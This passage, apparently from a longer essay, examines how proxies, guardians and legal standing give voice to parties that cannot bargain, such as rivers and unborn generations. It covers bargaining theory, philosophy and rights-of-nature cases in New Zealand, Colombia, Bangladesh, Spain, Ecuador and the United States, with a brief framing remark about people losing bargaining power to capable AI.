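# Institutional proxies for parties who cannot bargain: rivers, unborn generations, and people facing more capable AI

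## Why some parties cannot bargain, and what a proxy is

An institutional proxy is a person or body with a recognised role in a decision process, whose task is to put forward the interests of an absent party, meaning one that the decision affects but that cannot take part in making it or argue its own case. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who represents people not yet born. Elsewhere, legislatures and courts have appointed guardians, which are proxies who speak and act for one named party, such as a river. The usual reason for creating these offices is that decision-makers attend to those who can reward or punish them, and rivers and future generations can do neither. The World Commission on Environment and Development gave this reason in 1987, writing that future generations do not vote and that "they have no political or financial power; they cannot challenge our decisions"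 (quoted in Zwarthoed 2018, *Political Representation of Future Generations*).

The question now arises for living people too, because AI systems are taking over work and decisions that employers and governments have until now needed people for. If that continues, people could keep the right to speak but have little that anyone else needs, and so little to bargain with.

### What an agreement is worth to each side

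The standard account of bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash, who asked in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) how much two rational people should each expect from a chance to cooperate. He started from each person's fall-back, or disagreement point, which is what they would have if they failed to agree. He then set conditions for a reasonable answer: no other available deal should leave both people better off, two people in identical positions should gain equally, and removing options that nobody would have chosen should not change the result. Nash proved that only one outcome meets these conditions, the one with the largest product of the two people's gains over their fall-backs.

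With money the rule becomes simple arithmetic. Suppose two parties can make a total of T together, and that their fall-backs are a and b. The gain from agreeing is T − a − b. If one party takes g of that gain, the other takes the rest, and the product g × (T − a − b − g) is largest when g is exactly half. So each party gets:

own fall-back + ½ × (joint total − the two fall-backs)

In this example, the two parties can get 100 together, the weak party has a fall-back of 0, and only the amount the strong party could get alone varies.

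| Strong party's fall-back | Gain from agreeing | Strong party gets | Weak party gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The weak party has the same needs in every row, and it bargains as skilfully as the strong party, since Nash assumed equal skill. Its share falls to nothing only because the strong party needs it less. Nash considered only cases in which both sides could gain, so the last row is, strictly speaking, not a bargaining problem.

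Weakness in this sense has little to do with size. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) recalls negotiating for a company over how to split a $5 million saving on ingredients with a partner 2,000 times larger. The larger firm asked for 80%, arguing that the money meant so little to it that it needed a larger share to be equally pleased. Nalebuff's side replied that if the money meant so little to the larger firm, it could easily give up 80%. Nash's rule gives each side half whichever argument one prefers, because the saving depended on a deal and either side could refuse.

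In other models, a party in a hurry does worse. In the best known, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982 and *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) summarises, two sides take turns proposing how to split a sum that shrinks with every refusal. Two equally patient players each get close to half, with slightly more for whoever proposes first. A more impatient player gets less, so someone who needs the money by Friday should expect to do worse than the table suggests. But even this model assumes that each player can refuse an offer, which a river cannot do.

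Nash also considered only situations in which neither side can affect the other without its consent. Absent parties lack that protection. Nobody needs a river's agreement to dam it, so its fall-back is whatever the builder chooses to leave. Suppose the strong party in the second row could push the weak party's fall-back from 0 to −20 without lowering its own. Under the formula, the gain from agreeing would rise to 40, and the weak party's half would be 20, leaving it with 0 instead of 10.

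### Hume's powerless creatures

Two centuries before Nash, the Scottish philosopher David Hume reached much the same conclusion through moral philosophy. In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argued that justice, by which he mainly meant the rules of property, exists only because it is useful. To test the claim, he imagined situations in which justice would be useless. If nature gave everyone more than enough of everything, nobody would bother to divide it up. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for seizing whatever will keep him afloat.

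Hume then imagined a species living among humans that could reason but was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel the effects of its resentment. He wrote that the laws of humanity would bind us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that justice would not restrain how we treated them, and that they would own nothing in their own right and keep their possessions only by our permission.

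Hume thought animals were plainly too weak for justice to apply to them. His two human examples fit the argument less well. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves as far above the "Indians" as humans are above animals, and had thrown off justice and even humanity in dealing with them. He also wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery and denied them property, although he believed that women's charm and social skill usually broke the men's hold. The colonial case suggests that in practice the stronger side decides who is too weak for justice, since the Europeans only imagined the gulf and acted on it anyway.

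Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, examined Hume's account of humane feeling and concluded that it gives the vulnerable some protection, but not enough. The feeling extends to every creature that can suffer, yet people act on it mainly for family and friends, and Hume does not call them vicious for stopping there. It also gives way when the interests of the weak conflict with those of the strong, which is when the weak most need protection. And the strong decide what kindness requires. In an example Zagorac takes from the philosopher Michael Ridge, travellers with an advanced spaceship find a people whose planet is about to become uninhabitable. The inhabitants refuse to leave, and the travellers, meaning well, move them by force. This is an interpretation of Hume's text, not a measurement of how the strong behave, though Hume's remarks on colonisation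 support the same conclusion. Zagorac also notes Brian Barry's observation that humans could be the weaker party Hume describes if they met a species with more advanced technology.

### The reply: justice does not depend on strength

Many philosophers accept Hume's description of power but reject his moral conclusion. They hold that what we owe someone does not depend on what she could do to us or for us. Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, argues this using the case of people with severe mental disabilities. Social contract theorists picture justice as the terms that rough equals would accept for mutual advantage, and John Rawls, whose version Nussbaum considers the strongest, starts from Hume's conditions. Nussbaum's counterexample is Sesha Kittay, a woman in her late twenties who loves music and will never walk, talk or read. Under a theory built on bargaining among equals,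 her needs can be considered only after the bargainers have designed the basic institutions. Nussbaum adds that Kittay's situation is continuous with everyone else's, since people start life dependent on others and usually end it that way if they live long enough. Nussbaum instead bases justice on the dignity of human beings as needy and social animals.

Thompson (2010) points out in *Representing Future Generations* that future generations cannot be parties to a social contract, because the contract will help to settle which people come to exist. Self-interested parties would also have little reason to save for them. A rule that every generation must save cannot make earlier generations save more than they did, so those who adopt it give up resources and get nothing back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice takes the exclusion of severely disabled people and future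 generations as a reason to doubt that justice applies only among those who cooperate. It also describes a narrower view, on which we owe justice to anyone with the capacity to act justly in return. That view would include future generations but exclude animals and, presumably, rivers.

The reply seems right about what the strong owe, but it does not address Hume's other point, that those who cannot make their resentment felt keep what they have only because the strong allow it. If Sesha Kittay has a claim of justice, someone else still has to press it for her.

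Democratic theorists make a similar demand through the all-affected interests principle. In Robert Goodin's wording, quoted by Zwarthoed, everyone whose interests a decision will probably affect should have the right to take part in making it. But future people may far outnumber present ones, so if each had one vote, they could win every time. Possible solutions include giving future people a smaller say or limiting what present voters may decide, for instance through a veto. Ludvig Beckman argues that the principle does not cover future generations, because a decision affects people in the relevant sense only when it fixes their legal rights and duties, and later generations can always rewrite the laws they inherit. Thompson stresses, however, that many of the laws' effects are irreversible. For example, repealing a statute does not bring back a resource that people used up while it was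 in force.

Evidence about outcomes can defeat the argument for proxies from justice between generations, but not the argument from democratic inclusion. If the aim is justice, Zwarthoed observes, a proxy is a tool, so an advisory commission is good enough if it gets the same results as a seat in parliament, and a proxy whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits should be abolished. If the aim is democratic inclusion, the absent party ought to have a share of power whatever the results.

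### Voice, appointment and retaliation

An absent party may lack three separate things: a voice, the power to appoint and dismiss whoever represents it, and the power to retaliate.

| | Voice | Power to appoint and dismiss | Power to retaliate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivers | None, ever | None | None |
| Unborn people | None while the decision is open | None | None |
| Living people | Usually | Often, through elections or by hiring someone | Varies: votes, strikes, lawsuits, refusing to buy |

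A poisoned river makes people ill, but this is no use in a negotiation because nobody can offer to stop the illness in return for better treatment. Unborn people will eventually be able to condemn the decisions that affected them, but by then they can't punish those who made them. Zwarthoed notes that ordinary political representation relies on constituents who choose a representative, tell her what they want and watch what she does, but future people can do none of this.

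Living people vary a good deal in which of the three they have. Infants, and adults as disabled as Sesha Kittay, come close to lacking all three. The women in Hume's example could speak but owned nothing, so a voice alone may not help a party much.

A proxy can speak for a river or an unborn person fairly easily. It cannot give them the power to appoint or dismiss it, so someone else has to choose the proxy. It can retaliate only with powers that others give it, as when a legislature grants it the right to sue or to delay a bill, and the legislature can usually withdraw those powers.

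### What makes someone a proxy

Many people say they speak for nature or for posterity. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, uses a three-part definition to separate them from actual institutions, and identifies 25 national or otherwise notable proxies in liberal democracies that meet it.

A proxy's function must be to bring the interests of future generations, as best anyone can construe them, into the decisions of a parliament or government. Rose requires regular access across all policy areas, because almost any decision might affect people not yet born. A body that contributes only at a yearly meeting does not qualify. A river's proxy would need regular access only to decisions that affect the river.

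A proxy also needs an actor, someone who holds the office and accepts its duties. Israel's Knesset Commissioner for Future Generations and France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations both remained in the legal texts after the authorities stopped filling the posts, and Rose does not count such an empty office as a proxy. A proxy may also serve other constituents, provided it gives future people's interests at least as much weight as all the other constituents' interests combined.

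Finally, the relevant audience must accept that the actor represents the group. For Rose that audience is the parliament or government, since only those who control a decision process can admit anyone to it. In Israel, gaining this recognition as commissioner required a degree and five years' work in a relevant field, and two years away from politics. A public committee nominated at least two candidates, and the Speaker of the Knesset appointed one in agreement with a parliamentary committee, so the people whom the commissioner was supposed to restrain controlled the appointment.

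This dependence on the goodwill of the powerful underlies an objection that Zwarthoed takes from Jensen, who named it after Baron Münchhausen, the fictional nobleman who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The objection is that living people who neglect the future will choose bad representatives for it and be bad ones themselves, while people who already care enough do not need representatives. Zwarthoed answers that hearing someone argue for the unborn may change how citizens and legislators see a policy. Whether it does is an empirical question. People can also fall between the objection's two cases, caring about their descendants in general but misjudging, or conveniently overlooking, what a particular law will do to them.

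A representative can act as a delegate, who carries out the wishes that the represented party has expressed, or as a trustee, who uses her own judgement about what is good for that party. Guardians of rivers and commissioners for the unborn have no instructions to carry out, so they can only be trustees. Living people can have either kind of representative, and they can protest when a trustee judges wrongly.

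A trustee whom nobody can correct may end up like Ridge's travellers, or may serve her own interests. Since the absent party cannot dismiss her, Zwarthoed suggests relying on what the political theorist Jane Mansbridge calls selection rather than sanction, which means taking care to choose someone whose motives already fit the job, as people do when choosing judges or nannies. Hungary, for example, requires its ombudsman for future generations to have a law degree and an excellent academic record on the environment, and to hold no other job or political office. Thompson would instead narrow the task. He argues that because nobody knows what future citizens will want, trustees should mainly protect those citizens' ability to decide for themselves, by keeping the democratic process working. This leaves a trustee with much less to guess, but it offers little guidance to the guardian of a river,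 because a river cannot make decisions.

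## Legal standing: how a river or an unborn person gets into court

The best-known power that a legislature or court can give a proxy is the right to sue. This depends on standing, the right to bring a particular complaint before a court. Courts generally want lawsuits to come from people with something at stake, so they ask the person suing to show an injury of their own. A river has no legal rights until somebody grants them, and a person who does not yet exist has not been injured. Traditionally, either could get into court only when a living person had a complaint about the same thing.

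### Stone's three tests

In *Should Trees Have Standing* (1972), the American law professor Christopher Stone made the classic case for giving legal rights to forests, oceans, rivers and the natural environment as a whole. He answered the objection that streams cannot speak by pointing out that corporations, universities and infants cannot speak in court either, and lawyers speak for them. When an old person can no longer manage his affairs, a court appoints a guardian, and Stone thought that a friend of an endangered river should be able to ask a court to appoint one for the river. People could still cut down some trees under his proposal, since the environment, like people and corporations, would have some rights but not every right.

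On Stone's definition, something holds legal rights only if a public body will review actions that seem to violate them, and only if it passes three further tests:

- Someone can bring a lawsuit in its name.
- The court counts the injury to it when deciding whether to grant a remedy.
- The remedy goes to its benefit.

Christopher Stone's "Should Trees Have Standing?" compares two ways the law could handle an injury before birth. In one society, the mother can sue over her own anguish and keep the money. In the other, the child sues through a guardian, for damage to the child. Both rules discourage people from harming unborn children, but the child holds a right only under the second.

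A polluted stream failed all three tests under the common law, the judge-made law the United States inherited from England. Only downstream landowners could sue, and they might not care, might be polluting the water themselves, or might depend on the polluter for a living. If 100 landowners each lost $100 a year, the total harm would be $10,000, but suing might not be worth the trouble for any of them. When a case did reach judgment, the court weighed the polluter's costs against the landowners' and ignored the harm to the fish. Any damages went to the landowners.

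In Stone's example, a factory does $10,000 of damage a year to a stream, but the landowners who sue can prove only $3,000 of damage to themselves. The factory may prefer to pay the $3,000 and keep polluting. An injunction ordering it to stop may not help either, because the landowners can agree not to enforce it in return for payment. If stopping would cost the factory $8,000 a year (Stone gave no figure), any payment between $3,000 and $8,000 leaves both sides better off than enforcement would, and the stream stays polluted. Nash's rule would set the payment at $5,500. If a guardian could also claim the stream's own $10,000, to spend on dredging and restocking it, the factory would save money by stopping.

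A right of this kind improves the river's fall-back position, but only if all three tests are met. If a guardian could sue but recover only the landowners' $3,000, the suit would not change the factory's calculation.

### Mineral King

The U.S. Supreme Court had a chance to adopt Stone's idea within months, in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972). Walt Disney Enterprises planned a $35 million ski resort for 14,000 visitors a day in Mineral King, a Californian valley next to Sequoia National Park. The Sierra Club, a conservation organisation, sued to stop federal officials from approving it. The Court accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife can count as an injury, but it required the party suing to be among the injured. The club had never said that its members used the valley, relying instead on its long record of concern for such places. The majority saw no objective way to let the club sue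 on that basis while refusing any other group or citizen with the same concern.

The club had sued in its own name, so the majority did not decide whether the valley could have sued. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, thought the valley should be able to sue. He noted that ships and corporations already appear as parties, and wrote that the case should have been called *Mineral King v. Morton*. He proposed that people with "a meaningful relation" to a place speak for it. His examples for a river included canoeists and loggers, who might want different things for it.

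High Country News recounts that the club then amended its complaint to describe the harm to its members, and the resort was stopped. But the case was now about how the roads and ski lifts would affect hikers, when the real dispute was about how they would affect the valley. *Standing for Rivers, Mountains—and Trees—in the Anthropocene* (Takacs, 2023) reports that Stone found this grotesque. He also conceded that standing only gets a claimant into court.

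### How rivers and a lagoon became legal claimants

Ecuador went furthest in letting people sue on nature's behalf. In 2008 more than 60% of its voters approved a new constitution. Article 71, quoted in translation in *Rethinking Nature's Rights* (Bustos, 2026), gives nature a right to respect for its existence and for the maintenance and regeneration of its life cycles. Any person, community or people can call on the authorities to enforce this right, so claimants don't need to have been harmed themselves. The first people to use it, in 2011, sued over damage to the Vilcabamba River that had also eroded and flooded their own property. The court found that the river's rights had been violated, and ordered the defendants to clean up and to apologise for starting a road without an environmental permit.

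More than seventy Ecuadorian cases have followed. Ordinary legislation cannot remove a constitutional right, but a new constitution could. In November 2025 voters refused to call an assembly to write a new constitution, which environmentalists had feared would delete the rights of nature.

New Zealand used a statute and let far fewer people act on a river's behalf. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled historical claims by Māori tribes of the Whanganui River against the Crown. Section 14 makes the river, from the mountains to the sea, a legal person with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities" of one. An office of two people, Te Pou Tupua, must exercise those rights in the river's name. Collins and Esterling (2019) point out in *Fluid Personality* that this includes suing those who harm the river. Other people cannot sue in the river's name merely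 because they care about it.

Parliament gave the river fewer grounds to sue than the word "person" suggests. Unless the Act expressly provides otherwise, section 16 leaves existing private property rights alone and creates no rights to water. Officials deciding matters that affect the river must "recognise and provide for" its status under some laws, and "have particular regard to" it under others. They keep their discretion, though they must state in any written decision how they met the requirement. An official who ignored the river would be open to challenge, but a decision to approve a project after properly considering the river would be much harder to attack.

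Spain combined New Zealand's use of legal personality with Ecuador's rule that anyone may sue on nature's behalf. Law 19/2022, which began as a citizens' petition with more than 600,000 signatures, gives legal personality to the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon in the south-east of the country, and to its basin. The lagoon has rights to exist and evolve naturally, and to protection, conservation and restoration. Any person or organisation may sue in its name, and a claimant who wins recovers the costs of the case. Vox members of parliament challenged the law, arguing among other things that it was too uncertain. The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge in November 2024, with some judges dissenting, and accepted that parliament may create a new kind of legal person to protect the environment.

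In India a court acted without any such statute. In March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, a northern state, declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons in a case that had begun with encroachments on land beside a canal. It drew on the rivers' sacredness to Hindus and on earlier rulings that treated Hindu idols as legal persons, and it named senior officials to act as the rivers' parents. The state government appealed, noting that both rivers also flow through other states and asking whether the officials would have to compensate the families of flood victims, since legal persons have liabilities too. The Supreme Court stayed the order in July 2017. A stay only suspends an order while the appeal is pending, though Bustos describes this order as overruled.

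### Unborn people

Nobody has given future generations the kind of legal personality that the Whanganui has. The two best-known judgments reached them in other ways.

In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), Filipino children, suing through their parents, asked the courts to make the environment secretary cancel the country's timber licences. They said they represented their own generation and generations yet unborn. The Philippine constitution requires the state to protect the people's right to a balanced and healthful ecology. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court reinstated it. The Court held that the children could sue for succeeding generations because each generation has a responsibility to preserve the environment for the next. It reasoned that the children were also performing that duty by asserting their own right.

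This is about as direct as recognition of the unborn has been, but the ruling was limited. The children could sue because they had a constitutional right of their own, so the case did not test whether anybody could sue only on behalf of future people, over a harm that no living person will suffer. The court also cancelled no licences. It sent the case back for trial and allowed the children to add the licence holders as defendants, because they stood to lose if the licences were cancelled.

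In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to treat the unborn as claimants, holding that people not yet born have no fundamental rights in the present. Young people, including the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, had brought the case to challenge a 2019 climate law. Article 20a of the German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with responsibility for future generations in mind, but individuals cannot sue to enforce that article on its own. The court also turned away two environmental associations that had tried to sue as advocates of nature, because German law provides no such standing.

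The young people still won, by relying on their own future freedom. The court read Article 20a, together with the climate law's temperature goal, as committing Germany to limit warming, which leaves only a finite amount of carbon dioxide to emit. A government advisory council had estimated Germany's remaining share at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The climate law allowed most of this to be emitted by 2030. After that, the state would have to cut emissions so sharply that it would restrict almost every freedom, because almost everything people do still causes emissions. The claimants would be alive to bear those restrictions, and the law was already making them hard to avoid. It therefore affected their rights in 2021, even though the restrictions lay years ahead.

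The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate emissions after 2030 in more detail, and parliament did so within months. The state's duty to future generations helped determine what the law had to contain, but it was living people who had standing to sue. This method works well when young people and the unborn have the same interests. It would do little about buried waste that starts to leak in 300 years, because nobody alive today could claim that the leak restricts their freedom.

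### An international court adopts the idea

In *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (also cited as OC-32/25), issued in May 2025 at the request of Chile and Colombia, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights set out what states must do about the climate emergency. Bustos calls the court the first international tribunal to recognise the rights of nature. The court held that this recognition "does not introduce content that is alien" to the region's human rights law. It also held that states must avoid significant environmental damage and take positive steps to protect and restore ecosystems. According to I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*, the majority thought that treating nature as a rights-holder would give states more coherent and effective legal tools.

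Three judges dissented on this point, and Bustos, writing in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, found the tools hard to identify. The court did not make clear whether nature's rights follow from the human right to a healthy environment or are separate from it, whether they belong to all of nature or to particular ecosystems, or whether they confer legal personhood. An advisory opinion also has no claimant or defendant, so nobody obtained an order from it. Bustos does not oppose such litigation, and was a plaintiff in the 2018 case in which Colombia's Supreme Court recognised the Amazon as a rights-holder.

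### Where standing breaks

The clearest failure is a local law that passed all three of Stone's tests on paper. In February 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, adopted the Lake Erie Bill of Rights. It gave the lake and its watershed the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve", wording that Bustos finds in many American ordinances. The city or any resident could sue in the lake's name. Damages would equal the cost of restoring the lake, and the city could spend them only on that restoration.

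A farming business that used fertiliser in the watershed sued the city the next day. Supporters tried to add the lake as a party, but the federal judge refused, writing that a district court was "not the appropriate body to take that leap". In February 2020 he struck down the whole law. American law requires rules to make clear what they prohibit, and the word "flourish" did not tell farmers how much fertiliser they could use. The judge also found that the city had exceeded its powers by trying to override state law on a lake that borders four states and two countries. He suggested that Toledo could probably pass a valid law against water pollution if it drafted one carefully, and gave the example of Madison, Wisconsin, which had restricted fertilisers containing phosphorus.

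Other American attempts have failed because they conflicted with higher law. In 2022 a Florida court dismissed a case brought in the name of a stream, Wilde Cypress Branch, because state environmental law overrode the local charter it relied on. Bustos found no American case that claimants had won on the rights of nature. Part of the obstacle is that Congress has not authorised such suits. In 2004 a federal appeals court saw no constitutional reason why Congress could not authorise a suit in an animal's name, as it does for corporations and ships. But the Supreme Court has since limited Congress's power to confer standing by statute, so even a federal law might not be enough.

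A court that recognises a river's rights must still decide who has to do what. Colombian courts have declared more than a dozen ecosystems to be rights-holders, usually repeating the same phrase about protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration, whether the ecosystem is a river, a forest or a mountain moorland. Bustos notes that they seldom explain what the phrase requires. The phrase also gives officials no way to weigh a river's right to exist against a community that wants the jobs from a mine. After a ruling recognised the rights of the Pisba moorland, coal miners complained that they had been left out of the decision, and the Constitutional Court struck the ruling down.

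Broad standing can also make disputes hard to finish. Stone imagined a guardian suing a polluter on behalf of a stream and losing, then a second guardian suing the same polluter on behalf of the whole river system, and perhaps a third on behalf of the entire water cycle. He thought courts could manage this by letting guardians join one another's cases, much as they manage class actions. Ecuador and Spain are more exposed to this problem because anyone may sue there.

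### Would ordinary environmental law do as well?

Sceptics argue that all this adds complication but no protection. Mauricio Guim and Michael Livermore, cited by Bustos, argue that concrete rights for people and organisations who want to protect the environment will achieve more than guarantees to abstract entities. Many countries already recognise a human right to a healthy environment. In every case Bustos surveyed, human claimants also alleged violations of their own rights, and Bustos concludes that they could apparently all have won under existing law. In the Colombian Amazon case, the young claimants had not asked the court to give the forest rights. The resort at Mineral King was stopped without the valley becoming a party.

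One reply is that a survey of lawsuits leaves out the cases nobody brings. Most lawsuits involve injured people because they are the ones who usually sue, but a river whose neighbours all worked for the polluter may never appear in a lawsuit at all. Stone's other two tests suggest a second reply. Takacs observes that a human right to a healthy environment does not guarantee that its holders can get into court, or that nature will benefit if they win. Neighbours who win damages, for example, can keep the money and leave the river as it is.

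These replies show that ordinary pollution law often has gaps, but a legislature could close many of them without making a river a legal person. It could let anyone sue over pollution, set limits that a farmer can measure, and make polluters pay for restoration. For a stream threatened by fertiliser, those changes would probably work better than a right to flourish. The case for legal personhood is stronger where the harm is harder to list in advance, or where someone has to negotiate on the river's behalf. That is because New Zealand's version comes with an office whose holders must act in the river's interests even when no neighbour complains.

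## Guardians for rivers and forests, and what changed on the ground

A guardian may have the right to sue on a river's behalf and still do little for it. Much depends on who appoints the guardian, whom it answers to, how much money it has and what it can compel others to do. New Zealand, Colombia, Bangladesh, Spain and Ecuador have made different choices on these points. Researchers have since studied what happened in Colombia, Bangladesh and one Ecuadorian forest.

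### How the guardians differ

A legislature or court can appoint guardians for nature or let anyone act on nature's behalf. Gurman and Kieser (2025) compared 12 arrangements in *Who is entitled to speak for nature?* They found that only two, Ecuador's constitution and a Bolivian law, rely on the general public, while eight appoint someone to speak for nature. The remaining two, in Australia and Oregon, give nature no rights but have an organisation that holds water rights for the benefit of rivers.

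The iwi (Māori tribes) name one of the Whanganui River's two guardians, and the Crown names the other. *Representing Rights of Nature* (May, Bruce and colleagues, 2024) describes two bodies that support the guardians, an advisory group of iwi and government members and a wider strategy group that also includes businesses. The guardians can sue for the river and carry out a landowner's functions on its behalf, and the settlement came with a fund. The iwi and the Crown were on opposite sides of the claims that the 2017 Act settled, and sharing the appointments prevents either from filling the office alone.

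Spain divided the work on the Mar Menor among three committees. A Committee of Representatives, made up of officials and local citizens, proposes and oversees protection. A Scientific Committee of independent experts chooses indicators of the lagoon's health and suggests how to restore it. May and colleagues describe the third, the Monitoring Commission, as the lagoon's guardian. Eight town councils each appoint two of its members after every municipal election, and the other members represent business, unions, fishing, farming, environmental groups and others. Voters can therefore change much of the commission, but some of its members represent industries that it has to monitor.

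Ecuador has no such office, so no one can control the guardianship by appointing a friend, but no one has a duty to act either. The University of Oxford's *Rights of Nature* adds that Ecuador leaves it unclear who pays for a case and who is liable, whereas New Zealand's law settles both.

| | Who chooses the guardian | Whom it answers to | Money | What it can compel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
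| Whanganui, New Zealand | Iwi name one member, the Crown the other | Has a legal duty to act in the river's interests | A fund from the settlement | Can sue; officials must take the river's status into account |
| Atrato, Colombia | The environment ministry acts for the state; seven organisations send 14 community guardians | The ministry, and the seven organisations | Community guardians have no budget of their own | Oversees 13 court orders, but other agencies carry them out |
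| All rivers, Bangladesh | The court named an existing state commission | Ministry of Shipping | About $400,000 a year in 2022 | Nothing; it can only advise |
| Mar Menor, Spain | Eight town councils fill 16 seats on the Monitoring Commission; other groups also have seats | Town councils, after each election | A claimant who sues and wins recovers the costs | The commission monitors and informs; anyone may sue |
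| Nature in Ecuador | Nobody; anyone may act | Nobody | Unclear | Whatever a court is willing to order |

### Bangladesh: one commission for every river

*Case study report on rights of rivers in practice* (Rodríguez-Blásquez, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published by the Stockholm Environment Institute in June, is the most detailed follow-up of guardians at work. It covers Bangladesh and Colombia, and draws on research papers, policy documents, press reports, and interviews with six people in Bangladesh and five in Colombia. The team chose officials, academics and campaigners who knew the cases well, including some of the river's guardians in Colombia. The team took no measurements in either river, so the study is much better evidence of how the guardians work, and what gets in their way, than of whether the water is cleaner.

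The Turag flows through Dhaka and carries untreated waste from factories, homes and farms. In 2016 the organisation Human Rights and Peace for Bangladesh sued over illegal building and earth-filling along its banks. Three years later the High Court Division of the Supreme Court declared every river in Bangladesh a legal person. It appointed the National River Conservation Commission, which had existed under the Ministry of Shipping since 2014, as their guardian. The commission's members are civil servants, apart from one permanent member from a non-governmental organisation, and riverside communities have no seats.

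The court issued 17 directives that, on paper, made the commission a powerful guardian. One required any agency planning a project on a river to first obtain the commission's certificate of no objection, which would have amounted to a veto. Others called for officials to publish lists of people who had seized river land, and to bar those people from bank loans and from standing for election. But one of the companies in the case appealed in 2020, and the directives lost their binding force.

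Without them, the commission can do little more than advise the relevant ministry when someone reports pollution or illegal building. It cannot cancel a factory's permit, and the power to evict belongs mainly to district administrators under a 1950 law. Responsibility for the country's 1,400 rivers is spread across 35 agencies in 13 ministries. In 2022 the commission had 48 officers and a budget of about $400,000, or less than $300 per river.

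By the end of that year, the commission also had a list of 37,000 encroachers from a survey that cost about $2.8 million, seven times its annual budget. It decided not to publish the names. That decision is the best evidence in the Bangladeshi case of capture, where a body meant to check an interest comes to serve it. Failing to evict a factory is weaker evidence, because a commission may simply lack the power to do so.

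Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues describe a second possible case of capture. The commission had been working with the inland water transport authority to reduce pollution in the Buriganga, another of Dhaka's rivers. The work ended after a leading figure at the commission lost the post, allegedly because of pressure from the industries responsible for the pollution. That account comes from one interviewee, and the study does not identify anyone who asked the commission to withhold the list. Neither episode proves capture, but the risk is clear when the guardian belongs to a government that also wants to build on rivers and ship goods along them.

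Gurman and Kieser recall that people once used the idea of speaking for others to justify letting husbands represent their wives and masters represent their servants. In those cases too, the representative often stood to gain from ignoring the person represented.

In 2020 the commission tried to get its powers back by proposing a bill that would have written the certificate of no objection into statute. The bill failed, and nothing further had come of it by May 2026.

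Some people living beside the rivers have done worse since the judgment. Alison Dyke, who co-wrote the study, told Inside Climate News (*Rights of Nature Laws Are Coming Up Against Legal Systems*) that the authorities regard informal riverside settlements as encroachment and pollution, and have cleared them. A guardian that treats every encroacher alike may act mostly against the poorest, who usually cannot hire lawyers as a factory owner can. The residents had no seat on the commission from which to object.

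### The Atrato: a strong voice and no budget

The Atrato runs through Chocó, a rainforest region of Colombia where most travel, food and social life depend on the river. Mining has left unhealthy levels of mercury and lead in its fish and in local children. In 2015 four grassroots organisations of Afro-descendant and Indigenous people brought a tutela, a Colombian court action to protect constitutional rights. Lower courts dismissed it, but the Constitutional Court took up the case, inspected the river basin at the communities' request, and in November 2016 declared the Atrato a holder of rights. Its 13 orders to the government included making plans to clean up the river and end illegal mining, studying the effects on people's health, and funding the work.

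The court first planned for two guardians, one from the state and one from the communities. The communities objected that no single person could represent such a large and varied basin. The environment ministry now acts as the state's guardian, and seven community organisations send 14 guardians, half of them women, from the upper, middle and lower river. These community guardians are trustees for the river, but they are closer to delegates for the people who live along it, because their organisations sent them and they report back.

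The guardians have changed how officials work. They insisted on holding meetings in the basin and drew up calendars that fit official plans around local harvests and customs. One guardian, quoted by Inside Climate News, said one of their greatest achievements was that institutions no longer decide about the region from a desk in Bogotá. The environment ministry has adapted more than most. Being a guardian can be dangerous in Colombia, which has repeatedly ranked as the deadliest country for environmental defenders.

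The guardians have much less influence over money. They need state help even to attend meetings, and they do not control the budgets or the agencies that carry out the court's orders. More than 30 state institutions are involved, and no one clearly leads them. Community members said that several took 18 months to two years to receive formal notice of the judgment and start responding to it. Town and regional governments have tended to treat the judgment as an unwanted expense. The clean-up plan, adopted in 2019, runs until 2040. Officials had to revise it in 2025 because the first version was too ambitious to carry out.

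Meanwhile, the mining has spread. One interviewee estimated that it affects about 50,000 more hectares of the basin than before the judgment. Others described projects to restore around 300 hectares for $2.2 million and nearly 7,000 hectares for $5.2 million. Even if both projects succeed completely, they will restore about one hectare for every seven that mining has newly affected.

The 50,000 hectares is one person's estimate, not a survey result, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The direction of change is more credible, since Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues also found little sign of lasting ecological improvement. The judgment may still have made a difference, because the price of gold has roughly tripled since 2016 and mining might have spread even faster without the ruling.

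Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues conclude that guardians with real community membership are better placed to turn a river's rights into lasting practice than guardians who rely on administrative authority alone. Their evidence supports this conclusion about participation, since the Colombian guardians got officials to listen and kept pressing them for years, and the Bangladeshi commission did not. The study gives no reason to rank one arrangement above the other on the condition of the rivers themselves.

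The next few years may be harder for the Atrato. In June 2026 Colombians elected Abelardo de la Espriella president, and he has promoted more mining and fossil fuel production.

### Los Cedros: the companies left

Los Cedros, a cloud forest in north-western Ecuador, is home to more than 200 species at high risk of extinction, including spider monkeys and spectacled bears, and supplies drinking water to surrounding communities. In 2017 the government approved two mining concessions covering two-thirds of the forest. ENAMI, the state mining company, and its Canadian partner, Cornerstone, began exploring for copper and gold.

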